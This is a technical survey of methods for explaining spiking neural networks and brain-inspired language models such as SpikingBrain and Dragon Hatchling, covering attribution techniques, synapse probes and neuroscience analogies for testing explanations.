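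Sotero and colleagues proposed thermal integration as a replacement for gradients. The method divides the image into 64 patches and sets the neurons and attention links for each patch to random on-off values, keeping their average activity the same. It then restores them in stages and credits each change in the output to the patch just restored. The patches' scores therefore sum exactly to the total change in the output.

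On six tests that removed or restored patches, thermal integration had an average rank of 3.33 among ten methods and never ranked below fourth. Shapley sampling with blurred patches averaged slightly better, at 3.28, but did much worse on some tests. Each version of Shapley sampling, whether it hid patches with black, blur or grey, ranked first on the tests that hid them the same way. A high score may therefore mean only that the method and the test hide patches the same way. Thermal integration avoids having to choose what to replace patches with, but it needs 13,328 runs of the network per image, and Sotero and colleagues tried it only on small networks.

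### Finding the few filters that matter

De Laet, Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues, in *SVEBI* (2025), looked for the internal units behind each class. Their method first runs all the training images through the network and records how active each filter is, averaged over time. It then fits a weighted sum of these activities to the network's own predictions:

minimize ‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖², with Σ|w| ≤ μ for each class

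X holds the filters' activity for every image, L holds the predicted labels, and W holds each filter's weight w for each class. The cap μ forces most weights to zero, and filters with non-zero weights count as relevant. If two filters carry the same information, this kind of fit may give only one of them a non-zero weight, so a filter with zero weight could still matter.

To explain one image, SVEBI adds up the activity maps of the relevant filters in a layer and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In a photograph of a dolphin, early layers emphasized the water and the last layer emphasized the animal.

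De Laet and colleagues tested a small network on handwritten digits (98.79% accurate) and a 19-layer network on photographs of 50 kinds of animals (89.83%). In the larger network, about four-fifths of the relevant filters were in the last convolutional layer. Ablating the relevant filters for a class always reduced accuracy on that class more than ablating the same number of random filters. The random filters may have been less active, though, so some of the difference could come from removing more spikes.

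The team also compared heatmaps using insertion and deletion tests. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a high insertion score is good. Deletion blackens those pixels first, so a low deletion score is good.

| Method | Digits, insertion | Digits, deletion | Animals, insertion | Animals, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNN-Grad | 0.820 | 0.329 | 0.275 | 0.209 |
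| SNN-IG | 0.781 | 0.168 | 0.359 | 0.128 |
| SVEBI | 0.846 | 0.352 | 0.758 | 0.197 |

SVEBI scored far better than the other methods on insertion for animals, but SNN-IG scored best on deletion for both tasks. De Laet and colleagues suggest that the shape of the heatmaps explains the difference. SVEBI's smooth maps restore whole patches, which a network can recognize more easily than the scattered pixels that gradient methods pick out. Removing scattered pixels, however, does more damage. The insertion score may therefore partly measure smoothness.

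Averaging over time also hides the order of spikes. SVEBI cannot distinguish a filter that fires at the first two of four time steps from one that fires at the last two.

### Turning a network into logical equations

Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, looked for pixels that guarantee an output instead of scoring each one. Their neurons have no leak and return to zero after a spike, and every weight is either 0 or 1, or else −1, 0 or 1. Each neuron at each time step becomes a variable that is true if the neuron spikes. Suppose a neuron has three inputs, a, b and c, with weights of 1 and a threshold of 2. At the first step, it spikes exactly when this is true:

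(a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c)

At later steps, the equation also includes any potential left over from earlier inputs.

A program called a solver can then check whether some of the pixels guarantee the output, whatever values the others take. The search starts with the whole image and tries removing one pixel at a time. It leaves a pixel out if the remaining ones still guarantee the output, and otherwise puts it back. If a, b and c all spike, the search can remove a, but must then keep both b and c. If it removes c first, it ends with a and b, which is also a correct answer.

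The search ends when no remaining pixel can be dropped, but a smaller set may exist. Suppose pixels x, y and z are all on, and the output occurs whenever x is on or y and z are both on. A search that drops x first ends with y and z, although x alone would be enough.

An explanation can include silent pixels as well as active ones, so this method handles absent spikes directly. Kar and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels:

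| Possible weights | Hidden neurons | Faster solver | Slower solver | Average pixels in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 8 | 192 seconds | 11.1 hours | 98 |
| 0, 1 | 16 | 483 seconds | 5.8 hours | 214 |
| 0, 1 | 32 | 491 seconds | 10.7 hours | 164 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 32 | 1 hour | not reported | 280 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 64 | 47 minutes | not reported | 432 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 128 | 16 minutes | not reported | 437 |

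The slower solver accepts only true-or-false formulas, so the equations must list every combination of inputs that could reach the threshold. For a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 inputs. The faster solver can also do whole-number arithmetic, so it needs only the condition that at least 50 inputs are active.

Kar and colleagues compared their results with those of SHAP, a popular program that estimates Shapley values by sampling. On average, 47% of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer, so they could not have affected the output. The share fell from 57% with 10,000 samples to 37% with a million, which suggests that much of the error came from sampling. The logical method can never include such a pixel, but avoiding this error doesn't require a solver, because anyone who has the weights can find the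 unconnected pixels and delete them from SHAP's results.

The networks in these tests were small, with one hidden layer of at most 128 neurons. Those with weights of 0 and 1 distinguished only the digits 1, 5 and 9. Each explanation covers the output at one time step and uses only the input at that step, so it doesn't show how earlier spikes contributed. An explanation of 437 pixels covers more than half the image, which makes it hard for a person to learn much from it. It is this large partly because the guarantee must hold for every possible value of the other pixels, including values that make the image look nothing like a digit.

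### Groups of neurons that fire together

Some information may depend on how many neurons fire at once, which scores for single neurons can miss. In *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026), Maria Papadopouli's team looked for groups of neurons that fired together in a spiking ResNet, an image classifier with connections that skip over layers. The network had 18 layers and was 72.18% accurate on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The team showed it 10,000 test images for four time steps each and recorded about 8,000 neurons per layer.

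For each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, the team calculated a correlation called the spike time tiling coefficient:

½[(P_A − T_B)/(1 − P_A T_B) + (P_B − T_A)/(1 − P_B T_A)]

P_A is the share of neuron A's spikes that fall on the same step as a spike from B, and T_A is the share of all steps at which A spikes. P_B and T_B are the same measures for B. If both neurons spike at 10% of the steps and half of each neuron's spikes coincide with the other's, the coefficient is 0.42. If they fire independently, the coefficient is about zero.

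The team then shifted the recordings in time 150 times to see what correlations chance would produce. It counted a pair as functionally connected if its real correlation was more than four standard deviations above the average of the shifted ones. Between 7% and 14% of pairs passed, depending on the layers. Two layers of 8,000 neurons each have 64 million pairs. If the shifted correlations followed a bell curve, about 2,000 of those pairs would pass by chance.

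A neuron's group is all the neurons in the previous layer that are functionally connected to it in this way. Most of the time, few members of a group fired together, and the neuron stayed nearly silent. Its firing rose sharply only in roughly the top 8% of joint-firing events, when between 5% and 16% of the group fired at once. During these events, the neuron's spikes were also a more reliable sign of the image's class. The number of active members predicted the neuron's response about as well as their identities did.

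Not all neurons fitted this pattern. When testing whether the response curves were stable, Papadopouli's team excluded neurons that fitted the expected shape poorly. That removed 11 neurons in the last layer but 5,946 in a middle one, out of roughly 7,000 to 8,000 active neurons.

As a control, the team shuffled the weights within each layer and repeated the analysis. In the early and middle layers, correlations remained about as strong and common as before, but the characteristic response curves disappeared. In the deepest layers, coherent groups no longer formed. Correlation between two neurons is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything, but the response curves depend on the learned weights.

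The study doesn't show that the groups cause their target neurons to fire. Two neurons can be correlated because they respond to the same kind of image, and some group members have no direct connection to the target. The team left causal tests for future work. One test would silence part of a group during a rare joint-firing event and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of spikes from neurons outside the group.

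### The network as a dynamical system

Because a network's response also depends on its state, input scores alone may not explain its output. Dynamical-systems analysis treats the state as a point that moves according to a rule:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), input)

Here x lists the values that describe the state. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, and the memories in Hopfield's network are stable fixed points. In a spiking network, membrane potentials keep rising and resetting, so researchers usually work with firing rates averaged over a short window.

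Suppose two groups of neurons compete to determine the answer, and d is the scaled difference between their firing rates. Without new input, it changes as follows:

d(t+1) = d(t) + 0.1[d(t) − d(t)³]

The fixed points are −1, 0 and 1. Near 0, a small deviation grows by about 10% per step, so 0 is the border between the two answers. Near −1 or 1, a deviation shrinks by about 20% per step. An input that moves d from −0.02 to 0.02 therefore reverses the final answer. Once d has settled near −1, a shift of the same size, 0.04, shrinks to less than 0.005 within ten steps. Whether a spike changes the output can therefore depend on when it arrives.

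In a large network, the fixed points are not obvious from the equations. In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak published a method that starts from many recorded states and adjusts each one until the network's update rule would barely change it. They trained an ordinary network to remember three on-off values and found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination. The method relies on gradients, so a spiking network first needs a smooth approximation based on firing rates. Oh and Lee's theorem suggests that the approximation works best when the leak is slow. The approximation loses any pattern that depends on exact spike times.

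The state of a thousand neurons has at least a thousand dimensions, but activity may vary mainly along a few directions. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of neurons whose activity varies most. An investigator can plot two or three of these combinations over time to see when runs that end in a wrong answer separate from those that end in the right one.

A small variation in neurons' activity can affect the output more than a large one. Suppose two neurons often become more active together, and this shared change has a variance of 100, while the difference between them has a variance of 1. The shared change accounts for 99% of the variation, but an output neuron that subtracts one from the other responds only to the difference. To find out which pattern affects the output, the investigator can shift the state along each direction in a replay and compare the outputs.

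### Choosing a method for one mistake

Nguyen and colleagues describe a home-sensor network that labelled a breakfast as lunch. Explaining this error requires a method that compares two classes and accounts for the timing of sensor spikes. The Spike Activation Map gives the same map for both labels. SVEBI averages over time and looks for image filters, and the logical method would require a network with much simpler weights. Integrated gradients could work, but Bitar and colleagues tested their versions on image spikes and pixels, and only on inputs that the network had classified correctly.

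Temporal Spike Attribution suits this case because it scores each class separately. Nguyen and colleagues found that activity from the cupboard sensor counted towards both meals, but more strongly towards lunch. The network's bias input, which spikes at every step, counted against both meals, and slightly more against breakfast over most of the period.

If a network has no hidden layer and its output neurons never reset, the investigator can calculate each contribution exactly. The following example uses invented weights and b = 0.9. The activity column sums each input's spikes after the leak, so a spike from two steps ago counts as 0.81.

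| Input | Activity | Weight to breakfast | Weight to lunch | Effect on lunch's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard, spiked at the last two steps | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.19 |
| Fridge, spiked two steps ago | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| Bias, spikes at every step | 10 | −0.030 | −0.025 | +0.05 |
| Toaster, silent | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |

Lunch wins by 0.20. The cupboard contributes most, but removing its spikes still leaves lunch ahead by 0.01. Removing only the bias leaves lunch ahead by 0.15, while removing both puts breakfast ahead by 0.04. The toaster's score in the table is zero, but a single spike from it at the current step would have put breakfast ahead by 0.10.

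If the network has hidden layers, the contributions no longer simply add up. The investigator could use Temporal Spike Attribution to choose likely causes, then test these by replaying the input without them. If the home had 12 sensors, even testing every combination of sensors would take only 4,096 runs.

The explanation may still not lead to a fix, because the network receives sensor spikes but not the time of day, and a person opening a cupboard looks much the same at breakfast as at lunch.

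## Inspecting spiking and brain-inspired language models

A large language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Most such models are transformers with billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers use the labels "spiking" and "brain-inspired" for three kinds of language model:

- Converted models start as ordinary transformers. Developers convert them to spikes and train the result a little further. An investigator can compare a converted model with the original.
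- Models trained with spikes use spiking neurons from the start, usually with surrogate gradients. SpikeGPT, a 2023 model with 216 million parameters, is an example. It has no ordinary original, so a comparison needs a separately trained transformer.
- Models with brain-like rules borrow an idea such as Hebbian learning, but their units exchange ordinary numbers.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes neuromorphic computing as promising but not yet ready for production at the scale of the largest models. Developers therefore still rely on graphics processors. This helps investigators, because software on a graphics processor can record any value without the readout limits of Loihi 2 or SpiNNaker 2.

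### How a converted model encodes numbers as spikes

In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5-7B, an open transformer with about seven billion parameters, into two models. One is the same size as the original, and the other has 76 billion parameters and uses about 12 billion of them for each token.

Their neurons have no leak, and after a spike each one subtracts its threshold from its membrane potential. The threshold adapts to that potential, which keeps neurons from falling silent or firing too much. Each neuron turns an activation, the number that a unit passes on, into a whole number of spikes. If the activation is 2.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the neuron spikes 5 times, which represents 2.5. With a threshold of 0.8, 5 spikes would represent 4, so an investigator has to record the thresholds as well as the spikes.

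SpikingBrain supports three ways of sending the count:

| Format | How it sends a count of 5 |
|---|---|
| Binary | Five spikes of equal value |
| Ternary | Five spikes of equal value, with negative spikes available for negative numbers |
| Bitwise | Two spikes, worth 4 and 1 |

In the bitwise format, more spikes don't necessarily mean a larger activation. A count of 7 takes three spikes (4 + 2 + 1), while a count of 8 takes only one. An investigator who assumed a rate code would rank 7 above 8.

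All these spikes encode one activation for one token. The membrane potential therefore doesn't carry information forward from earlier text, although it might in a smaller spiking network. SpikingBrain keeps that information in its attention layers.

Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, used a cheaper conversion that needed less than a tenth as much text:

| | SpikingBrain | SpikingBrain2.0 |
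|---|---|---|
| Original model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
| Parameters | 7 billion and 76 billion | 5 billion |
| Further pretraining | About 150 billion tokens | 14 billion tokens |
| Sparsity of the spike trains | 69.15% | 64.31% |
| Accuracy | Comparable to open transformers | Over 95% of the original's on average; spike coding costs 0.69% |
| Hardware | MetaX graphics processors | Nvidia graphics processors, plus a simulated neuromorphic design |

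In the simulation, the spiking design needed 70.6% less chip area than an ordinary 8-bit design and 46.5% to 48.1% less power, depending on the clock speed.

The sparsity figures count time steps without a spike, not neurons that stay silent. A neuron that spikes in 5 of 16 time steps is active, even though 69% of its steps are empty. A model could therefore reach SpikingBrain's figure with every neuron active for every token. This sparsity saves energy, but it doesn't reduce the number of neurons an investigator has to explain.

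### Which transformer tools should survive conversion

Conversion rounds the activations, replaces some of the attention layers and changes the weights through further training. These changes affect the standard tools differently:

| Tool | What it does | Likely effect of conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Swaps activations between two runs to see whether the output changes with them | Should still work |
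| Decoder | Predicts a property of the text from activations | Probably needs retraining |
| Sparse autoencoder | Rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features, which people then try to name | Probably needs retraining |
| Gradient attribution | Scores inputs by the effect of very small changes | Needs surrogate gradients, as in other spiking networks |
| Attention map | Shows how much each token draws on earlier tokens | Depends on the type of attention |

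For most of these tools, an investigator can ignore the individual spikes and multiply each count by its threshold, which gives back the rounded activation. The rounding probably matters little, since it lowers SpikingBrain2.0's performance by only 0.69%. Further training could matter more, because a decoder learns which combination of units represents a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, and training may change that combination. Patching doesn't depend on a learned combination, so it should transfer best. However, if a threshold depends on many units, swapping one activation also changes the other counts, so the investigator should hold the thresholds fixed.

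Attention maps need more work. For each token, an attention layer calculates a query q, a key k and a value v, which are lists of numbers. An ordinary layer stores the key and value of every earlier token, then compares the current query with each key to decide how much of each value to use. Half of the attention layers in the smaller SpikingBrain do this for only about the last 4,000 tokens. The other half use linear attention, which adds everything into one table S of fixed size:

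Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ

oₜ = qₜSₜ

Here o is the layer's output. Substituting one equation into the other gives oₜ = Σ(qₜ·kₛ)vₛ, where the sum runs over all tokens s up to the current one. Each token contributes its value multiplied by the match between its key and the query. An investigator who records keys and values as the model runs can therefore calculate each token's contribution to that layer's output exactly, which most attribution methods can't do.

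The investigator needs more than a snapshot of S, because different texts can produce the same table, just as different input patterns can leave the same weights after Hebbian learning. SpikingBrain2.0 also updates only some sections of its tables for each token, so the investigator needs a record of which ones it updates.

Sparse autoencoders are of uncertain reliability even for ordinary transformers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compare autoencoders with random baselines and point to a growing number of negative results in practical tasks, which cast doubt on whether the features are meaningful. A converted model needs the same control, because people may find plausible names for features that owe little to training.

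A direct test of whether a tool still works after conversion would apply it to the original transformer, to the converted model with spike coding switched off, and to the converted model with it switched on. Any difference between the two converted versions would come from the spikes, while any difference between the original and the converted model without spikes would come from the new attention layers and the extra training. An accuracy score can't replace this test, because two networks can reach the same answers by different internal steps.

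### Dragon Hatchling's fixed weights and fast synapses

Dragon Hatchling, a language model from the company Pathway, is one of the models that borrow brain-like rules. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, present it as interpretable by design. They found that versions with 10 million to one billion parameters predicted text about as well as transformers of the same size built like GPT-2, a 2019 model.

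The model has fixed weights, which ordinary backpropagation sets during training, and a table of fast synapses σ, which starts empty and changes as the model reads. Each neuron has two activity values, X and Y, neither of which can be negative. For each token, the model usually goes through these four steps eight times:

1. Read the fast synapses. Neuron j receives A(j) = Σ X(i)σ(i,j), and every synapse then fades slightly.
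2. Update the fast synapses. If activity Y(i) comes just before activity X(j), σ(i,j) rises in proportion to Y(i)X(j).
3. Pass A through fixed excitatory and inhibitory connections. If excitation is stronger, multiply the surplus by the neuron's own X to get its new Y. Otherwise Y is zero.
4. Pass Y through another set of fixed connections to update X.

The update in step 2 is a Hebbian rule. If Y(1) = 0.5 and X(2) = 0.8, the synapse from neuron 1 to neuron 2 gains 0.4. With an invented fading factor of 0.99 per token, that gain would shrink to about 0.15 after 100 tokens. The stronger synapse biases the model towards neuron 2 when neuron 1 is active again. In the synaptic theory of working memory, by contrast, facilitation depends only on the sending neuron.

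Kosowski and colleagues describe the neurons as spiking, but the trained model exchanges ordinary numbers. They argue that spikes could replace these numbers. If neuron 1 spikes with probability 0.5 and neuron 2 independently with probability 0.8, both spike 40% of the time, so the average gain is 0.4, the same as multiplying the two numbers. A spiking version would be noisier than the model they trained.

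The Hebbian rule is also closely related to linear attention, since both add up products of two activity patterns. An online author discussion of *The Dragon Hatchling* describes the rule as "visible as a short-term attention mechanism". SpikingBrain's table S is therefore a similar kind of memory, but Dragon Hatchling spreads its activity over far more units than SpikingBrain, uses only positive values and leaves most units at zero.

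These properties are central to the argument that the model is interpretable. Only about 5% of the Y values are above zero at a time, although Kosowski and colleagues didn't train the model to be sparse. Each synapse therefore changes rarely, which should make it easier to link each change to a word. Activity also falls when the text is predictable. In a test with a repeated eight-letter word, 4.0% to 7.5% of the neurons in one layer were active while the model memorized the word, and about 2.5% during the repetitions. Among the fixed weights, the strongest connections form clusters more often than they would in a random network.

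The trained version doesn't store σ, which makes the memory harder to inspect. Kosowski and colleagues studied synapses in a model with 49,152 neurons, or about 2.4 billion possible synapses per layer. Instead of σ, the model stores 256 numbers per neuron, about 12.6 million in all. To study individual synapses, they reconstructed σ from the model's activity.

Because of compression, different sets of synapses can produce the same memory. Each sending neuron has a fixed list of 256 numbers, and a receiving neuron's memory is roughly the sum of these lists, weighted by the synapses. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and three sending neurons had the lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A synapse of strength 1 from the third neuron would leave (0.6, 0.8) in memory, and so would a synapse of 0.6 from the first combined with one of 0.8 from the second. The reconstructed table would show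 different synapses in the two cases, but the model would behave identically from then on if the rest of its state were the same.

### The currency synapse

Kosowski and colleagues trained this 49,152-neuron model on European Parliament transcripts in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. They searched the reconstructed synapses for ones whose values differed between sentences with and without a given concept. They named one the "currency synapse" and another the "country synapse". The currency synapse strengthened after both "British Pound" and "livre sterling", so it did not depend on a single spelling.

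To check the currency synapse, they had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies. They compared the synapse's values for the two groups with a Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic, U, counts the pairs in which a sentence from one group scores higher than a sentence from the other. The currency sentence scored higher in 2,368 of the 2,500 possible pairs (94.7%). The probability of a difference this large occurring by chance was below 10⁻¹⁴.

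Kosowski and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.86. The usual formula gives a slightly higher figure:

2U/(n₁n₂) − 1 = 2 × 2,368/2,500 − 1 = 0.89

A correlation of 0.86 would need a U of 2,325. The discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion that this synapse responds much more strongly to the currency sentences.

The synapse would be less useful as a detector if the concept were rare. If the values in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 90% of currency sentences would also flag about 16% of the others. If only ten of 1,000 sentences mentioned currencies, that threshold would flag nine of them and about 155 others.

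The result also provides little information about the other synapses. A single attention head, which covers a quarter of a layer's neurons, has about 151 million possible synapses. Kosowski and colleagues report finding "a few" that respond to recognizable concepts, but give no count or percentage alongside the test. An untrained network of the same size might also contain some synapses that separate the two groups of sentences, because its neurons would still respond differently to different letters. Repeating the search on such a network would show how much of the result comes from training.

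Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* (2026) calls the result "proof of interpretability" and says that each synapse consistently represents a single concept. A test that starts from a concept can't establish this. The currency synapse might also respond to prices, budgets or numbers, which the politics sentences may have mentioned less often. The investigator should start from the synapse, collect the passages that strengthen it most across a large body of text, and have people who don't know the expected answer label them. Sentences about inflation that name no currency, or about a pound of apples, would make better controls than sentences about politics.

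The test doesn't show that the model uses the synapse either. Kosowski and colleagues describe no ablation with it, and Pathway mentions intervention only as something users "may be able" to do. To test for a causal role, an investigator could hold the synapse at zero while the model translates "British Pound" into French. If the model uses the synapse, "livre sterling" should become less likely, and the drop should be larger than when the investigator zeroes another synapse of similar strength. Strengthening the synapse during a sentence about politics should also make currency words more likely.

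Compression complicates this test. Setting one reconstructed synapse to zero means subtracting a multiple of the sending neuron's list from the stored memory. The 49,152 lists must overlap because each has only 256 numbers, so the subtraction also changes the values the model reads for other synapses. Redundant synapses could hide the effect, as redundant neurons can in any ablation.

Outside work from 2026 has not yet filled these gaps. SlayerLab's *BDH vs Linear-Attention Baselines* compared Dragon Hatchling with four other designs on loss, a measure of error in predicting text. Dragon Hatchling had the lowest loss, at 2.6 to 2.8, beating the others by at least 0.5. But Kosowski and colleagues put the loss of a model that predicts text only from which letters tend to follow which at about 2.4, so SlayerLab's models had barely begun to learn. The comparison didn't include the synapse test.

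CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes a better-trained version with 25.3 million parameters and a loss of 1.41. It calls the synapse results "compelling probes", but says that a synapse is useful as an explanation only after careful causal and statistical checks. It also notes that the original paper has no full comparison with sparse autoencoders or with methods that trace circuits through a transformer. A reader in the online discussion of *The Dragon Hatchling* had similarly objected that the synapses are less impressive because autoencoders already recover concepts from ordinary models. The results of Korznikov and colleagues weaken that objection, but they also show why the synapses need their own random controls.

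Pathway has since applied the design to reasoning. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a model that solves puzzles through repeated internal calculation, without putting its intermediate steps into words. Pathway (2026) reports that the model has 150 million parameters and scored 29.5% on the public version of ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles. Without written steps to read, an investigator would depend much more on interpreting the internal state.

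### Whether sparse activity makes a model easier to understand

The argument for sparsity is that investigators have fewer active units to examine for each token, and each unit is less likely to represent several unrelated things. When most units are active at once, a concept may exist only as a pattern across all of them, in which case labeling individual units will not identify it.

A small percentage can still be a large number, though. Dragon Hatchling has many more neurons than a transformer with the same number of parameters, as the models that Kosowski and colleagues compared show:

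| Parameters | Dragon Hatchling neurons | Active at 5% | Transformer's feed-forward units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 32,768 | 1,638 | 1,920 |
| 800 million | 1,048,576 | 52,429 | 6,144 |

At the smaller size, an investigator would have almost as many active neurons to explain in each layer as in the transformer. At the larger size, if 5% were still active, there would be more than eight times as many. Sparsity would then help only if the individual neurons were much easier to interpret.

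Sparse units can also have several meanings. A neuron that fires for 1% of tokens might respond only to currencies, or it might respond to currencies, chess openings and the word "Tuesday".

A fair experiment would start with models that differ mainly in sparsity. Researchers could train several versions of Dragon Hatchling on the same text, using a penalty or a change in threshold to set how many neurons are active. They could also train transformers to the same loss and the same scores on a range of tasks. Each design would need several copies with different random starting weights. To test spikes separately from sparsity, they could switch the spike coding of a converted model on and off.

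Before seeing any results, the researchers would fix a list of perhaps 200 concepts and behaviours. Separate teams would try to explain each model, with equal time and computing power. The transformer teams could use decoders, patching and autoencoders, because comparing only the transformer's raw units would unfairly favour the sparse model. Some teams would unknowingly receive models with shuffled weights, to measure how often people find convincing explanations in models with no learned structure.

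The teams would then use their explanations to predict how the model responds to new text, and what happens when someone removes or strengthens the parts they named. The researchers would score these predictions, including any predicted side effects on unrelated text. They would also pick neurons and synapses at random, so that they wouldn't judge the whole model by a few striking examples.

The claim for sparsity would gain strong support if teams predicted the sparse models more accurately for the same effort, and if this advantage shrank steadily as more neurons became active. If Dragon Hatchling did better at every level of sparsity, the advantage would probably come from another part of its design. If the advantage appeared only at 25 million parameters, the question would remain open for large models, where the number of active neurons grows fastest.

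## Testing whether an explanation is true

An investigator can record every value in a spiking language model that runs on graphics processors, and can often replay a digital chip's run exactly. This access makes experiments easier but does not show which explanations are true. Neuroscientists face the same problem, and one way to study it is to test their methods on a machine that engineers already understand.

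### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation based on these connections gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

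Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours of an animal. They simulated ten seconds of each game starting up, with nobody playing, and counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike. They then applied standard methods from neuroscience:

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several types | There is one physical type, and the groups reflect the surrounding circuits |
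| Compare switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors respond strongly to certain brightness levels | None of the five examples shown relates directly to brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Different rhythms in different regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | In Pitfall, no influence from the accumulator, which holds results, on the other registers | The accumulator does affect them |
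| Reduce all activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they explain little of the processing |

They also ablated each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
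| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly wrong. Each of the 186 transistors that stopped only one game belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that the game happened to need while starting up, so it would be misleading to call them "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Pitfall transistors". Jonas and Kording think the result is unlikely to carry over to other games.

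The methods missed how the processor is organized. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends signals that make other circuits add numbers or move them between small stores called registers. Students can learn this account and use it to predict what the chip will do with a new program. Jonas and Kording also mention two practical standards for understanding a system. One is being able to repair it, and the other is being able to replace a part with a substitute that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Full access to the simulation doesn't by itself meet either standard. The simulation would reproduce a fault accurately, but someone would still have to work out the cause.

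### How far the comparison applies

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a processor is very different from a brain, whose neurons have far more inputs than transistors, work more slowly and in parallel, and are products of evolution. But they argue that many of the differences should make the processor easier to analyse, because it has fewer parts, only one type of transistor and no random noise. If a method fails on the processor, neuroscientists need some other reason to trust it on a brain.

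The comparison is weaker for trained networks. All three games ran on the same transistors and differed only in the program stored in memory, so no study of the transistors alone could have revealed what distinguishes Donkey Kong from the other two. In a trained network, the weights determine much of what a program would. Ablating a neuron is therefore more like deleting a few lines of the game's code than breaking the processor.

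The choice of behaviour also limited the results, because starting a game uses many kinds of computation. Jonas and Kording suggest that ablation would have revealed more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. For example, if the chip had only added numbers, the transistors whose loss changed the sum would have helped locate the adder. On a neuromorphic chip, an investigator can often design such a task.

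### The same behaviour from different parameters

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed that even a detailed description of behaviour may not identify the mechanism. They studied a small circuit, found in lobsters and crabs, whose neurons fire bursts in a fixed, repeating order. Their model had three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six strengths and each neuron five or six versions, then simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 combinations.

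About 4 million of these circuits fired in the right order. For a stricter test, the team took 15 measurements, such as the length of a cycle, from recordings of 99 lobsters. A total of 452,516 circuits (2.2% of all those tested) fell within the animals' range on every measurement. In these circuits, six of the seven synapses could have any strength tested, from zero to strong enough to almost determine the receiving neuron's voltage. The seventh was nearly always weak.

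Even when Prinz and colleagues selected circuits that matched a chosen example to within 10% on every measurement, most synapses varied over the whole range. Circuits with identical synapses also produced very different rhythms when their neurons had different properties.

An investigator who knew only the rhythm would therefore have almost half a million explanations to choose from. Averaging several working circuits could produce one that does not work. Suppose a behaviour requires the product of two synaptic strengths to be 4. Networks with strengths of 1 and 4, or 4 and 1, both work. Their average has strengths of 2.5 and 2.5, whose product is 6.25, so it fails. Prinz and colleagues warn that averaging treats differences between animals as experimental noise. Averaging the weights of separately trained networks carries the same risk.

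In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulations can determine how much real circuits vary. Prinz and colleagues themselves note that a circuit might have less freedom to vary if it must also work under different chemical conditions. The objection matters less for artificial networks, because the simulated circuit is what is being studied. Newer simulations in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* also found wide variation, with seven of 15 parameters spanning more than 94% of their allowed range in circuits with similar rhythms.

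One response is to look for every explanation that fits. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* does this for the crab's version of the circuit by estimating which combinations of 31 parameters are consistent with the data.

### When wiring predicts function

The strongest evidence that wiring can predict function comes from the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a spiking simulation from the fly's connectome, a map of its neurons and synapses. All 127,400 neurons followed the same leaky integrate-and-fire equations. Each connection's weight was its number of synapses times 0.275 millivolts, positive or negative depending on the sending neuron's neurotransmitter.

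The value 0.275 was the only one the team fitted. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, at about 80% of its maximum rate. With this value, a single volley of spikes must arrive through about 162 excitatory synapses to make a resting neuron fire.

Shiu and colleagues then used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the flies extend their feeding tube, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 did too. The model was right about 95% of the types, but answering "no" for every type would have scored 87%. Its more impressive result was finding 10 of the 14 types that triggered extension, with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions the team could test, 91% agreed with the experiments. Excluding this screen, 84% did.

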